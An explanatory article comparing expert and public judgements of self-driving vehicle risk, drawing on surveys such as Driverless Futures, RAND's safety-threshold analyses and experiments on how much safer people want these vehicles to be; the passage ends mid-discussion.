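# Public and expert judgements of self-driving vehicle risk, and how much weight lay knowledge should have in governing the technology

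## Self-driving vehicles, two meanings of risk, and who counts as an expert

A self-driving vehicle does all the driving itself, at least in some places and conditions, with no human ready to take over. Companies have run such vehicles on public streets since the late 2010s, and people in some American cities can now hail a robotaxi, a self-driving vehicle that carries paying passengers. The people who build and study these vehicles often disagree with the people who share the road with them about how dangerous they are. Some of the disagreement is about facts, such as how often the vehicles crash, but much of it is about what "dangerous" means and whose judgement should shape the rules.

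Governments face the disagreement when they set a safety threshold, which is how safe a vehicle must be, usually compared with human drivers, before it may use the road.

### Self-driving and driver assistance

Most automation that private buyers have used so far is driver assistance, which can steer within a lane, keep a distance from the vehicle ahead or brake in an emergency while a human watches the road the whole time. Naiseh, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Trust, risk perception, and intention to use autonomous vehicles*, distinguish driver assistance from automated driving by whether a human must watch the road continuously. The industry uses a finer scale, which the engineering body SAE International first published in 2014.

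| Level | What the system does | What the human does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Warns, or helps for a moment | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest and watches |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watches constantly |
| 3 | Drives in certain conditions | May look away, but must take over on request |
| 4 | Drives in certain places and conditions, and stops safely if it fails | Nothing, within those limits |
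| 5 | Drives wherever a human could | Nothing |

Only Levels 4 and 5 fit the definition of a self-driving vehicle, and Level 5 remains hypothetical. John Krafcik, then head of the robotaxi company Waymo, told technology conferences in 2017 that fully self-driving cars had arrived. A year later he doubted that the industry would ever reach Level 5. The two views are consistent under the engineers' definitions, because Level 4 also counts as self-driving, but a buyer could easily find them confusing.

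Because the SAE levels of automation are numbered, people assume that each is a little better than the last. SAE International added a note in 2018 that the levels are names and carry no ranking, but few car buyers read engineering standards. Buyers mostly want to know whether they may stop watching the road. The answer changes from no to yes between Levels 2 and 3, but the numbering doesn't show that this step is bigger than the others. The level also leaves out where a vehicle can operate. An airport shuttle on its own track and a robotaxi in city traffic can both be labelled Level 4, and developers have given the same label to prototypes that still had a safety driver on board.

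Specialists also blur the line between driver assistance and self-driving. Naiseh and colleagues describe the Level 3 driver as having to stay alert, much as at Levels 1 and 2, which obscures the important step from Level 2 to Level 3. Park, Kim and Moon (2025), in *Why do people resist AI-based autonomous cars?*, call Tesla "the leader in autonomous vehicles" and illustrate this with its sales up to 2023, although the cars it sold then needed an attentive driver. Survey answers about "self-driving cars" therefore need careful interpretation, because respondents may be picturing a car that does not drive itself.

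### Risk as a number

Engineers usually use "risk" to mean expected harm, which is the probability of a harm multiplied by its severity. For vehicles they normally give it per mile. As an invented example, suppose a robotaxi fleet has 16 crashes that injure someone in 20 million miles, or 0.8 per million miles, while human drivers on the same streets have 4 per million. Someone who travels 5,000 miles a year could then expect to be in an injury crash once in 250 years by robotaxi and once in 50 years with human drivers. If that person loses an average of 30 days of normal life to such a crash, the expected harm is 0.12 days a year by robotaxi and 0.6 days with human drivers.

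Analysts compare the real crash records of robotaxis and human drivers in much the same way. The method is powerful because it puts different kinds of vehicles on one scale, but it leaves out who was injured and whether they had objected to the vehicles from the start. The fleet in the example would have the same crash rate whether all 16 crashes had injured its own passengers or all 16 had injured cyclists.

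### How safe is safe enough?

Someone still has to decide what level of risk is acceptable. In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), Chauncey Starr asked what society is willing to pay for safety and looked for the answer in accident statistics. He assumed that society had already reached, by trial, error and correction, an acceptable balance between the benefits of each technology and the deaths it causes. If so, researchers can infer what people accept from the record without asking them, a method known as revealed preferences.

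Starr separated voluntary risks, which people choose to take, from involuntary ones, and plotted deaths against benefits for each. The public seemed willing to accept voluntary risks roughly 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones. Acceptable risk also seemed to rise with the cube of the benefit, so people might accept eight times the risk for twice the benefit.

Starr's numbers did not hold up well when Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, fitted new curves to his data. For voluntary activities, risk rose with the benefit to the power of 1.8. The involuntary curve rested on four points, and one of them, natural hazards, had no measured benefit, so its position on the chart was arbitrary. Without that point, risk rose with roughly the sixth power of the benefit. The two new curves crossed, so there was no constant thousandfold gap between them. Individual points were also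 uncertain. Starr put the benefit of electricity at about $1,000 per person, while Otway and Cohen reached about $100 by another reasonable method.

They did accept that people treat a risk differently when they can control or avoid it, and that part of Starr's idea has lasted. It is hard to apply to self-driving vehicles because the same vehicle imposes both voluntary and involuntary risk. A robotaxi passenger chooses the ride, but the cyclist in the next lane has not agreed to the risk. Starr's own classification had this problem too. He put ordinary motor vehicles on his involuntary curve, although most drivers would say that they choose to drive.

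Accident records have a deeper limitation, which Otway and Cohen also raised. They show the deaths that happened, but people act on the dangers they perceive. In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon, and their husbands, to judge 30 activities and technologies, from swimming to nuclear power. The participants then rated each one on nine scales, including whether people took on the risk voluntarily, whether skill or care could protect them, whether the risk was new, and whether it killed people singly or in large numbers.

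The answers fell into two clusters, which Slovic described in a 1987 article in *Science*. Dread covers lack of control, potential for catastrophe, fatal outcomes, a gut feeling of horror and an unfair split between those who gain and those who bear the danger. Unfamiliarity, which Slovic called unknown risk, covers hazards that are new, hard to observe, slow to show their effects and poorly understood by science or by the people exposed. Perceived risk is a broader judgement of how dangerous something is, based on dread and unfamiliarity as well as the likelihood of harm.

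Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the 1978 study online in 2013 with 83 Americans, using the original list of activities and nearly the original wording. The ranking of risks had hardly changed. Dread counted for more than it had in 1978, and voluntariness and lack of control contributed more strongly to dread. Respondents gave nuclear power a risk score of 64 and motor vehicles 50, although cars kill and injure far more people.

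However, the respondents who had rated risks first thought that motor vehicles would have to be about eight times safer to be acceptable, and those who had rated benefits first said about five times. The sample was small and some answers look odd (skiing supposedly needed to be seven to twelve times safer), so the exact multiples deserve little weight and the direction matters more. Setting a safety threshold by comparison with human drivers assumes that the current risk of driving is tolerable, and many of these respondents thought it was not.

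### What dread and unfamiliarity predict

*Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026) applies Slovic's scheme to AI and to road safety. AI scores high on novelty and low on controllability, whereas traffic hazards are familiar and vary in how much dread they evoke. A self-driving vehicle combines the two, since it uses AI to drive in ordinary traffic.

If dread raises perceived risk, people will judge a self-driving vehicle more dangerous than a human-driven one with the same expected harm. Passengers have no wheel or pedals, so they cannot use their own skill to avoid a crash, and bystanders have had no say in being exposed to the risk. A fault in shared software could also affect a whole fleet at once, whereas one drunk driver could not. On this account, a single death should cause more alarm when software was driving, even if the death rate per mile is lower.

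If people worry about self-driving vehicles because they are unfamiliar, that worry should start high and fall as people get used to them. According to *Assessing the drivers risk perception during autonomous driving*, habituation lowers perceived risk even when the technical risk stays the same, so people can get used to a dangerous vehicle as easily as to a safe one.

Khan (2022), in *A Multiple-Case Study Exploring Risk Perceptions and Social Acceptability of Autonomous Vehicles*, analysed 1,442 survey responses from Hiroshima in March 2017 and 1,035 from March 2020. Dread and unfamiliarity were both significantly lower in the later survey. Khan credits two well-publicised demonstrations of an automated bus that Hiroshima hosted between the surveys. That is plausible, but without a comparison city it is hard to separate their effect from that of three years of other news.

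Khan also explains why the two factors need not rise or fall together. Telling people about hacking or system errors may make a vehicle less mysterious but more frightening. Letting them ride in one, or showing them what usually goes right, may reduce both the mystery and the fear.

### Several kinds of expert, several kinds of public

The claim that "experts say it is safe" is hard to assess without knowing which experts are speaking and about what. Developers have the code, the logs and the records of near misses, but they also have a product to sell. Independent safety engineers know how complicated systems fail, often from work in aviation or rail, but may see only the data that a company chooses to release. Regulators know the law, collect reports from several companies and must decide whether to allow the vehicles. Social scientists study how people judge risks and behave around machines,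 but most of them cannot judge whether the braking software works.

The public also consists of groups with different stakes in the technology. Passengers accept the danger in return for the ride, while pedestrians, cyclists and people in other cars are exposed to it without that benefit. Citizens who never encounter a self-driving vehicle may still care how these vehicles affect jobs, streets and bus services. Others, such as firefighters, taxi drivers, road crews and traffic police, deal with the vehicles directly in their work.

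These groups want different things from the same technology. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, describes pedestrians who wanted self-driving vehicles built into public transport for reasons of equity, which crash rates don't measure. Park and colleagues asked about the technology from a taxi driver's position. In their survey of 2,000 people, views on self-driving taxis changed how strongly acceptance was linked to perceived benefits and the technology's image.

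One person often belongs to several of these groups. An engineer at a robotaxi company who cycles to work and votes in local elections is an expert, a road user and a citizen. People's judgements of risk can also change with their position on the road. For *Perceptions of Autonomous Vehicles* (2018), Hulse, Xie and Galea surveyed 925 British residents in 2016 and asked each to rate the risk of accident and injury from several positions in heavy traffic. Respondents judged a self-driving car riskier than a human-driven one as passengers, but less risky as pedestrians. They were online volunteers, and few of them can have encountered a self-driving car on a public road, so the ratings reflect expectations. The reversal makes sense in Slovic's terms. A passenger who is used to driving gives up control, whereas a pedestrian never controlled the oncoming car and may prefer a driver that does not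 drink or text.

Lay knowledge is what people know about a technology or a place without professional training in that technology. It includes both sound local facts, such as which lane the delivery vans block every morning, and false rumours. Some of it is experience-based expertise, which is real skill or knowledge that a person gains by doing or living with something, without a formal credential. A blind man who has crossed city streets by ear for twenty years knows things about quiet electric cars that their designers may not.

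### Being believed and having a say

Suppose a doctor tells a patient that an operation carries a one in fifty chance of a stroke, and the patient weighs that against years of pain and decides whether to have it. The doctor has cognitive authority, the standing to have one's factual claims believed, while the patient has social authority, the standing to decide or to have one's wishes count in a decision. The patient can make the final decision without knowing the odds better than the doctor does.

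Levelling means giving experts and lay people equal cognitive authority, equal social authority, or both. If a patient insists that the risk of an operation is one in a thousand because a cousin came through fine, and the hospital records that figure as just as credible as the doctor's, it has levelled cognitive authority. If the hospital operates only when doctor and patient both agree, it has levelled social authority without treating their estimates as equally credible. People who disagree about levelling sometimes have different versions in mind.

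A patient knows some things better than her doctor, such as how bad her pain is, so cognitive authority depends on the question, and this applies to self-driving vehicles too. But the patient accepts a risk to her own body, while a city that allows or bans self-driving vehicles decides for everyone on its streets, including people who would have chosen otherwise.

Officials' responses to public worry depend partly on what they think causes it. According to the deficit model, people worry about a technology because they lack information, so informing them will remove the worry. Park and colleagues based one of their hypotheses on this pattern, reasoning that knowledge resolves uncertainty and lowers perceived risk, and so should raise acceptance. They found knowledge among the influences on acceptance, but a single survey cannot show whether learning makes people keener on the technology or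 keen people learn more about it.

Deliberation is a method in which a varied group of citizens learns about a question, hears experts, discusses it and then gives its views. It can look much like a public information event, since both present people with facts. But organisers who follow the deficit model take any worry that remains at the end as a sign that people still lack information, while organisers of a deliberation treat it as one of the results.

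## Surveys that asked experts and the public the same questions

The deficit model implies that the public would share experts' views on self-driving vehicles if it had the same information. One way to examine this is to ask both groups the same questions and see where their answers differ. Driverless Futures, a British research project, did this in 2021 and 2022, with questions about rules, regulation and public consent as well as safety.

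### Who took part

Researchers at University College London, UWE Bristol and City, University of London ran the project behind *Driverless Futures* (Tennant, Stares and colleagues, 2022). They based their questions on more than 50 interviews with experts and an earlier public dialogue. The survey addressed people as citizens, while most surveys on the subject treat them as future customers, so it asked who should write the rules as well as whether they would ride in a self-driving vehicle.

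The UK survey had 4,860 respondents in late 2021, and the US survey had 1,890 in February and March 2022. Both used commercial online panels with quotas for age and sex, so they missed people who don't join such panels. Most respondents had given the subject little thought. On a scale of engagement from 0 to 7, 62% of the UK sample scored 2 or less, which typically meant knowing a little about the vehicles and having either talked about them a few times or looked them up, but not both.

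For the expert survey, Tennant and colleagues emailed people they knew in the field and posted invitations on two Reddit forums. Of the 113 people who started, 80 finished the core questions and 73 answered all the questions about self-driving vehicles. Thirty-seven of the 80 were technical experts, meaning people who were developing the technology. The rest included social scientists and specialists in regulation, and about a quarter of the 80 were interested observers. The researchers admit that they use the word "expert" loosely.

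The UK public read a definition wider than Levels 4 and 5, since it included vehicles that drive themselves some of the time and need a human driver at others. The experts' shorter version mentioned only vehicles designed to drive themselves without a human operator, so the two groups may not have had the same vehicles in mind. The project description that Stilgoe (2025, *Driverless Futures*) deposited with the survey data refers to a 2016 death in a Tesla on Autopilot as the first fatal self-driving car crash, although Autopilot was driver assistance.

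### Where the answers differed

| Statement or question | Experts | UK public | US public |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lack of human common sense will limit how well self-driving vehicles drive | 31% agree | 60% agree | 53% agree |
| They should keep to the formal rules of the road in all situations | 36% agree | 80% agree | 67% agree |
| Other road users must be able to tell when a vehicle is driving itself | 46% agree | 86% agree | 79% agree |
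| Human-driven and self-driving vehicles should not share the same stretch of road | 74% disagree | 30% disagree | 36% disagree |
| How safe should they be? | Lower threshold on average than the public | 61% want them much safer than the safest human driver, or never in a serious collision of their own making | 62% want the same |
| The technology companies that understand the vehicles should regulate them | 77% disagree | 30% disagree | 25% disagree |
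| Their introduction should depend on support from a clear majority of the public | 12% agree (technical experts only) | 66% agree | 60% agree |

Some of the published figures conflict. The expert report puts public support for the majority condition at 76% in the UK and 70% in the US, ten points above the figures in the two public reports. The public reports also state that 61% of experts reject labelling, which is impossible if 46% are in favour. Neither error is large enough to reverse a gap between expert and public opinion.

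Most of the table suggests that experts have more confidence in the vehicles than the public does. They think the vehicles can mix with ordinary traffic, break a rule when it is sensible to do so and go unmarked. The safety answers are harder to interpret because people chose a low standard for different reasons. Nearly a fifth of the public in each country said that the vehicles need only match an average human driver, or that their safety doesn't matter. Yet 76% of these people would be uncomfortable riding in one, and one of the UK group had described self-driving vehicles as "Accidents waiting to happen." They seem to have dismissed both the question and the technology. Some experts interviewed for the study favoured a low threshold because they thought even a small improvement on human drivers would justify using the vehicles. Researchers have since run experiments on the public's demand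 for very high safety.

The public seems to hold conflicting views on human takeover. In the UK, 81% of drivers wanted someone on board who could take over, but 69% of respondents feared that people in the vehicle would react too slowly if asked to. Most technical experts were sceptical of human takeover, probably because research has documented its dangers. The public already suspected the same danger and still wanted a human who could take over, so telling people about slow reactions would tell them little new.

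### Where the gap ran the other way

Only 11% of the experts wanted the companies to regulate their own vehicles, compared with 41% of the UK public and 51% of the US public. The experts were more likely than the public to trust the companies to make the vehicles safe (53% did), but they still wanted outside oversight.

Part of this gap probably comes from the wording. Of the UK respondents who wanted companies to regulate, 73% also wanted national governments to do so and 89% wanted international standards, so many may have meant only that companies should have a part in regulation. But the public's views on authority are also complicated. About half of UK respondents had medium or high confidence in the companies to make decisions about introducing the vehicles, compared with 43% for national governments and 26% for the public itself. Two-thirds of the same sample wanted majority support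 as a condition. People can want the public to have social authority over a technology without thinking that the public would judge it well.

Experts were also less willing to accept deaths on today's roads. 46% of them agreed that we have to accept that there will always be some road casualties, compared with 67% of the UK public and 69% of the US public (the summary of the expert report gives 77% for the UK). Reducing deaths and serious injuries was among the top two transport priorities for 61% of experts, 33% of the UK public and 40% of the US public. The British public cared more about pollution and the American public about congestion.

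These answers help explain the lower safety threshold. People who find the current number of deaths intolerable have more reason to accept any vehicle that reduces it than people who are resigned to ordinary crashes. However, the order of the questions may have widened the gap, because the public answered the questions about today's roads first, while the experts answered them last, after several minutes of thinking about machines that might prevent crashes.

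### Where the experts disagreed with each other

On five questions, Tennant and colleagues found between 35% and 45% of the experts on each side:

- whether vehicles with faster reactions than humans should drive much closer to other vehicles
- whether countries should standardise the driving environment so that self-driving vehicles can work everywhere
- whether the vehicles should keep to the formal rules of the road in all situations
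- whether they would cope with the varied ways in which pedestrians cross the road
- whether pedestrians would want to communicate with them as they do with human drivers, or would get used to doing without

The public was fairly united on the third item and the experts were divided, although the table above makes it look like a disagreement between the two groups. The last two items are predictions about pedestrians, and a person who writes braking software has no special knowledge of how strangers behave at a crossing. The researchers found few large differences between technical experts and the other experts, and attributed the disagreement mainly to the early state of the technology.

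The three groups largely agreed on some points. About nine in ten people in each wanted investigators to have the vehicle's data after a collision, and 75% of experts and around 90% of the public wanted companies to be able to explain what their vehicles did.

### What people wrote in their own words

Before defining the term, the researchers asked the public what first came to mind when they heard "self-driving vehicles". They coded 55% of the UK answers as negative and 15% as positive. In the US survey by Tennant and colleagues, the figures were 49% and 17%. Respondents then received a definition and were asked whether the technology should go ahead and why. In response, 52% of the UK sample and 58% of the US sample were in favour. Of the UK respondents whose first reaction was negative, 38% went on to give neutral or positive reasons. The same survey could therefore be reported as showing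 public hostility or public support, depending on which question was cited.

Safety came up in 54% of the first UK answers. When people had to give reasons, the share of answers mentioning usefulness rose from 11% to 30%, mostly in the technology's favour. One person with a health condition expected to travel further and be more independent. Several cared about the kind of vehicle, and one wrote, "For public sector vehicles yes, for private no." Others wanted money spent on existing trains and buses instead. A scale from "definitely yes" to "definitely not" cannot record the view of someone who wants self-driving buses but not self-driving cars.

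*Public anticipations of self-driving vehicles in the UK and US* (2024), an analysis of the same answers, argues that governments should treat them as a source of "social intelligence" instead of trying to educate people out of their views. That approach suits the comments about buses, which concern what the technology is for. It is less suited to some people's comments that computers are always failing and that those in self-driving vehicles would too, because crash records can test that prediction. The answers also averaged only 27 words per person across the two questions, so they show what people care about better than how they would defend their views.

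### Interviews and focus groups

Experts and members of the public sound more alike when they talk at length than they do in the surveys. For *A comparison of the views of experts and the public*, Swain, Truelove and colleagues (2023) interviewed 11 experts and held eight focus groups with 34 members of the public. Five of the 12 themes they identified were favourable to self-driving vehicles, including the danger of conventional vehicles and easier travel for more people. Another five were unfavourable, including cybersecurity, the loss of driving skills and the danger of mixing self-driving and conventional vehicles. Most people in both groups were enthusiastic, with a sceptical minority in each. The experts came from fields as different as engineering and optometry, so the study does not compare the public with the industry.

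In *A future without drivers*, Strömberg, Ramos and colleagues (2021) held three separate two-hour discussions, one with ten residents of a southern Swedish city, one with five urban planners and one with five developers from the car industry. Each group sat around a map of an invented city, placed 3D-printed vehicles on it and imagined traffic about ten years ahead.

All three groups hoped for safer roads and better shared transport, but the developers were the most pessimistic about the technology. They thought companies and the media had made the public too optimistic, and one said his outlook had changed "when you've seen the difficulties close up". The residents and planners tended to think the technology was nearly ready and the law was holding it back. This doesn't necessarily contradict the British findings, because someone can believe that self-driving vehicles will eventually work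 well but will take longer to arrive than advertised. Robotaxis now operate in several American cities, so some of the developers' pessimism looks dated, though they were warning about hype around the technology as it was then.

The residents raised issues that the developers mostly did not. They asked what would happen to professional drivers, and who would load goods or help people in and out if there were no driver. One man's wife used a wheelchair and neither of them could drive. A working self-driving vehicle would give them great freedom, but a rule that passengers must be able to take over would exclude them. This lay knowledge is directly useful because it shows a drawback of the takeover requirement that most of the British public wanted.

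The study had one group of each kind, so it can show that these views exist but not how common they are. Some employers discouraged interested developers from attending, and those who attended hinted that questioning the company's vision would make them unpopular. Expert surveys may therefore miss some of the doubts inside companies.

Ho and Goh (2025) held seven focus groups in Singapore with drivers, non-drivers and developers for *Explicating multiple dimensions of public's and technology developers' mental models*. All of them saw benefits in self-driving transport services, but they differed notably over what could go wrong with the technology and what they feared for society.

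Professionals outside the industry also have both hopes and doubts. Rezaei and Caulfield (2021), in *Safety of autonomous vehicles*, surveyed 185 transport professionals in 2019, recruited mainly through LinkedIn groups. Most thought the vehicles could make roads much safer, but the answers suggested that crashes might become less frequent without becoming less severe. The leading technical worry was that a vehicle would misinterpret the people, animals and objects around it. In the wider project, which included a survey of 474 people in Ireland, professionals and road users had the same main concerns: security, legal liability and safety.

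### Weighing benefit against risk

Two people can agree on how risky and how useful something is and still disagree about whether it is good, because one minds the risk more. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) looked for this difference across AI as a whole in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*. They asked 119 academic AI researchers and 1,100 people in Germany about 71 things that AI might do within ten years, such as running companies or making society lazy. Each participant rated 15 of these for likelihood, risk, benefit and overall value, and the team converted the ratings to a scale from −100 to +100.

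They then fitted an equation to each group's answers:

overall value = constant + (benefit weight × perceived benefit) − (risk weight × perceived risk)

The benefit weights were similar, at 0.62 for the experts and 0.70 for the public. The risk weights were 0.20 and 0.36. To offset a rise in perceived benefit, perceived risk would have to rise about 3.2 times as much among the experts and 1.95 times as much among the public.

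The direction of this result is more certain than the exact ratio. The experts' risk weight could plausibly lie between about 0.08 and 0.31, given the published margin of error, and at the upper end their ratio would be close to the public's. The weights also describe a pattern across each group, found by comparing people who see more risk with people who see less. No participant had to trade a benefit for a risk.

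One of the 71 scenarios was AI driving cars by itself. The public rated it slightly more likely than the experts did (69 against 60) and much riskier (36 against −11). The public also gave it lower scores for benefit (22 against 55) and overall value (4 against 50). Averaged over all the scenarios, the two groups' risk scores differed by only 15 points, so they disagreed far more about driving than about most uses of AI. However, each person saw only 15 of the 71 scenarios, so only about 25 experts would have rated this one. They were AI researchers, who may not have known anything about vehicles.

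### How much of the gap comes from expertise?

Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Differences in expert and lay judgements of risk*, reviewed the nine studies that had compared expert and lay judgements and found little evidence that experts judged risks differently from the public, or more accurately. The early studies had weak methods. The later ones compared groups that also differed in traits such as sex, age and education, which are linked to how people judge risk, so apparent differences between experts and the public may be due to those traits rather than expertise.

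Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2002), in *An empirical test of the relative validity of expert and lay judgments*, asked insurance underwriters and university students to judge the likelihood of various lethal events. Both groups ranked the events quite well, and Wright and colleagues questioned the common assumption that professionals are better at judging the size of a risk. Their result concerns familiar causes of death, whereas a developer who has read a self-driving vehicle's near-miss logs has evidence about that vehicle that a student could not match by guessing.

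The objection applies to Driverless Futures, whose experts were almost 90% male. Studies in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* found that young, highly educated men tend to be the most positive about self-driving vehicles. In the UK survey, age, sex and place of residence explained only a modest part of people's attitudes, while general enthusiasm for technology explained much more. Experts averaged 3.66 on a five-point scale of this enthusiasm, compared with 2.85 for the US public and 2.34 for the UK public.

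Tennant and colleagues therefore compared the experts with the men in the most enthusiastic tenth of each public sample. The experts and these men gave similar answers on whether the technology should go ahead and on their comfort with riding in the vehicles or sharing a road with them. So expertise is not needed to explain why 71% of experts but only 23% of the UK public were definitely in favour of developing the technology. The comparison may overcorrect, since working with a technology can make people enthusiastic about it.

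The same doubt applies to confidence in the vehicles' driving. In the UK survey, people who supported the technology more also tended to be more willing to let the vehicles drive closer together, with a correlation of 0.40, where 0 means no link and 1 a perfect one. Much of the gap on common sense and shared roads could come from recruiting enthusiasts.

The gap between experts and the public on labelling is too large for sex alone to explain. In the UK sample, 86% of respondents agreed and 44% were men, so even if everyone who did not agree was a man, about two-thirds of the men must have agreed, compared with 46% of the experts. The combination of being male and unusually keen on technology could still explain the gap.

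The results on safety are stronger evidence that experts differ from the public in more than enthusiasm. Members of the public who liked self-driving vehicles were more likely than others to demand very high safety. If the experts were simply more enthusiastic, they should have set a higher threshold than the public, but on average they set a lower one. The same reasoning applies to regulation by companies. UK respondents who supported the technology were less likely to distrust the companies, so a group of enthusiasts should have been more willing to let the companies regulate. The experts were much less willing, although the ambiguous wording may account for some of the difference.

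The gap over majority support probably survives as well. Among the UK public, support for the technology was only weakly linked to rejecting that condition (a correlation of −0.16). The 12% of technical experts who agreed with it amount to about four people, but even in so small a group, no plausible error would raise that share to the public's 60% or more. The meaning of the gap is less certain. Technical experts may think a popular vote is a poor way to judge safety, or they may not want the public to be able to stop their work.

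### Surveys from before the robotaxis

Few people in these samples are likely to have encountered a robotaxi. The US survey included 152 residents of Maricopa County, Arizona, which contains Phoenix, where companies had tested and run self-driving vehicles on the streets for several years. Just over half had never heard of the services or had never seen one of the vehicles, and only three had used them. The technology has since become much more familiar. By early 2026, about one in fourteen American adults had ridden in a self-driving vehicle, according to Batur and Pendyala, transport researchers at Arizona State University, whose figures come from a national survey of 8,567 people.

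Familiarity may have changed the public's answers, as it seemed to in Hiroshima, and it may have changed the experts' answers too. Recent American polls have tracked the public's answers, but the newer surveys that pair the two groups are mostly about AI in general. Brauner and colleagues included only one scenario on driving. Rossi (2026), in *When experts and the public see AI differently*, summarises a larger pair of surveys that the Pew Research Center ran in 2024, with 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts. The experts were more optimistic in nearly every area, by about 30 percentage points on jobs, but their optimism about AI in offices and hospitals is weak evidence of whether they still want self-driving cars to be unmarked and held to a modest safety threshold.

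## Experiments on how safe people want self-driving vehicles to be

The experts who favoured a low safety threshold in the Driverless Futures survey argued that if self-driving vehicles kill even slightly fewer people than human drivers do, each year spent waiting for better ones leads to avoidable deaths. Researchers at RAND, an American policy research institute, quantified this argument and calculated how much driving it takes to tell whether a vehicle is safer than a human driver.

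### How many miles prove a vehicle safe?

In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) asked how far self-driving vehicles would have to travel without killing anyone to show that their fatality rate was no higher than the American rate for 2013, which was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven.

Let F be the chance of a death in any one mile, which for human drivers is 0.0000000109. The chance of driving n miles without a death is then (1 − F)ⁿ. Suppose that the self-driving vehicles are in fact exactly as deadly as human drivers. They might still cover a long distance without a death by luck, but the further they go, the less likely that becomes. To be 95% confident that luck is not the explanation, we need n to be large enough that such a run has only a 5% chance:

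(1 − F)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides, and using the fact that ln(1 − F) is almost exactly −F when F is tiny, gives

n = −ln 0.05 ÷ F = 2.996 ÷ 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

A test fleet of 100 vehicles, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour, would need about 12.5 years to show that its death rate is below the human rate, assuming no deaths occur. A single death would raise the distance required from about 275 million miles to about 435 million. Measuring the vehicles' death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet.

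Injuries are much more common than deaths, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so about 4 million injury-free miles would show that a vehicle injures people no more often than human drivers do. Robotaxi companies now run far larger fleets than the one in the example. Lorenzo Strigini, a specialist in software reliability whom Jones quotes in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), defended the reasoning but noted that it assumes the vehicle and its use stay the same. Developers update their software and expand into new cities, so older miles are weaker evidence about the current vehicle.

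### The cost of waiting

Kalra and David Groves estimated the harm from delaying self-driving vehicles in *The Enemy of Good* (2017). They compared a policy of allowing the vehicles once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with policies of waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of their scenarios for the United States.

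In the first scenario, people can buy vehicles in 2020 that are 10% safer than human drivers. These improve to about 90% safer by 2035, account for 80% of all miles after 40 years and save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the second scenario, regulators insist on near-perfect vehicles, which arrive in 2040, reach 80% of miles after 30 years and save 580,000 lives by 2070. Waiting for near-perfect vehicles therefore saves about 520,000 fewer lives.

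These figures are not forecasts, and nobody could buy such a car in 2020. In *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (2017), Kalra and Groves describe a model that calculates deaths from the user's assumptions about how fast travel grows, how quickly people adopt the vehicles and how fast the vehicles improve. Early introduction saved more lives in the long term in all 500 futures they tried. This is less surprising given that the vehicles in the model are already safer than human drivers when they are introduced.

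Near-perfect vehicles are on the road by 2035 in one scenario and 2040 in the other, so most of the 520,000 comes from the 20-year head start. People replace their cars slowly, so the technology that starts earlier has spread much further by 2070. Robotaxis may spread differently, since a company can enlarge its fleet without waiting for people to replace their cars.

Kalra thought the right answer was probably somewhere between 10% and near perfection. She warned that a backlash after one crash could halt the industry and lead to the most deaths of all. Her husband was then president of Nuro, a company developing self-driving vehicles, but RAND states that he had no influence on the work.

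RAND's two calculations are hard to use together. A 10% rule requires regulators to know when a vehicle is 10% safer than human drivers. But by Kalra and Paddock's method, a vehicle that really is 10% safer would have to be driven about 22 billion miles before its death record could show that it was safer at all. A regulator who applied the rule would therefore have to rely on other evidence, such as injury crashes, simulations or the company's own engineering case.

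### What people asked for

People do not usually think about safety in deaths per mile, so researchers have had to find other ways to ask how safe self-driving vehicles should be. Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*, surveyed 499 people in Tianjin, China, and randomly gave about half of them a questionnaire about human-driven vehicles and the rest one about self-driving vehicles. Each person saw a series of death rates and said whether they would never accept each risk, find it hard to accept, find it easy to accept or fully accept it. The survey did not ask directly how many times safer self-driving vehicles should be.

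Fewer people accepted higher death rates, and the pattern was regular enough to calculate the rate any given share of people would accept. Half the respondents accepted about 2.1 deaths a year per million people from human-driven vehicles but only 0.5 from self-driving ones. Across the range of answers, respondents wanted self-driving vehicles to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones, or to cause 75% to 80% fewer deaths.

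Both rates are far below the actual rate of traffic deaths. The World Health Organization's estimate for China was 188 deaths per million people, about 90 times the rate that half the respondents would accept from ordinary cars. Like the Americans whom Fox-Glassman and Weber surveyed, the respondents tolerate far more risk on the road than they say is acceptable. The comparison between the risks they would accept from the two kinds of vehicle is therefore more informative than the finding that half of them wanted self-driving vehicles to be hundreds of times safer than today's traffic.

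Liu, Wang and Vincent found a similar ratio in South Korea when they asked 549 people the same kind of question in *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*. Respondents wanted self-driving vehicles to be 5.5 times as safe in terms of deaths, 4.0 times for injuries and 3.5 times for property damage. The Chinese ratios were 4.7, 2.4 and 3.5.

The researchers then checked the result by describing a self-driving taxi five times as safe as the average driver to 120 young Koreans and comparing their ratings with those that other students had given an average human taxi driver. The two groups found the risk about equally acceptable (4.6 out of 10). Willingness to ride was 5.6 for the self-driving taxi and 6.0 for the human driver, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The sample is too small to distinguish a ratio of five from four or seven, but the check makes it unlikely that the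 ratio is just a product of the first method.

For *How safe is safe enough?*, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) asked people in the United States to imagine that Uber or Lyft offered self-driving cars. In the first study, 1,745 people used a slider to choose the minimum safety they would need before riding, from 0% (as many accidents as the average driver) to 100% (no accidents). Only 11% would ride in a vehicle that was 10% safer than average, the level in RAND's permissive policy.

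Questions about percentages of accidents are hard to answer, and the researchers suspected that many people had read theirs as a ranking. Their second study therefore asked 896 people what percentage of American drivers the vehicle should outperform. The wording was still confusing because it illustrated safety with lifetime odds of dying and then asked for a ranking. A third study used the same scale with 1,925 online workers in May 2018, two months after an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in Arizona. On average, they wanted a self-driving car to be safer than 79% of drivers.

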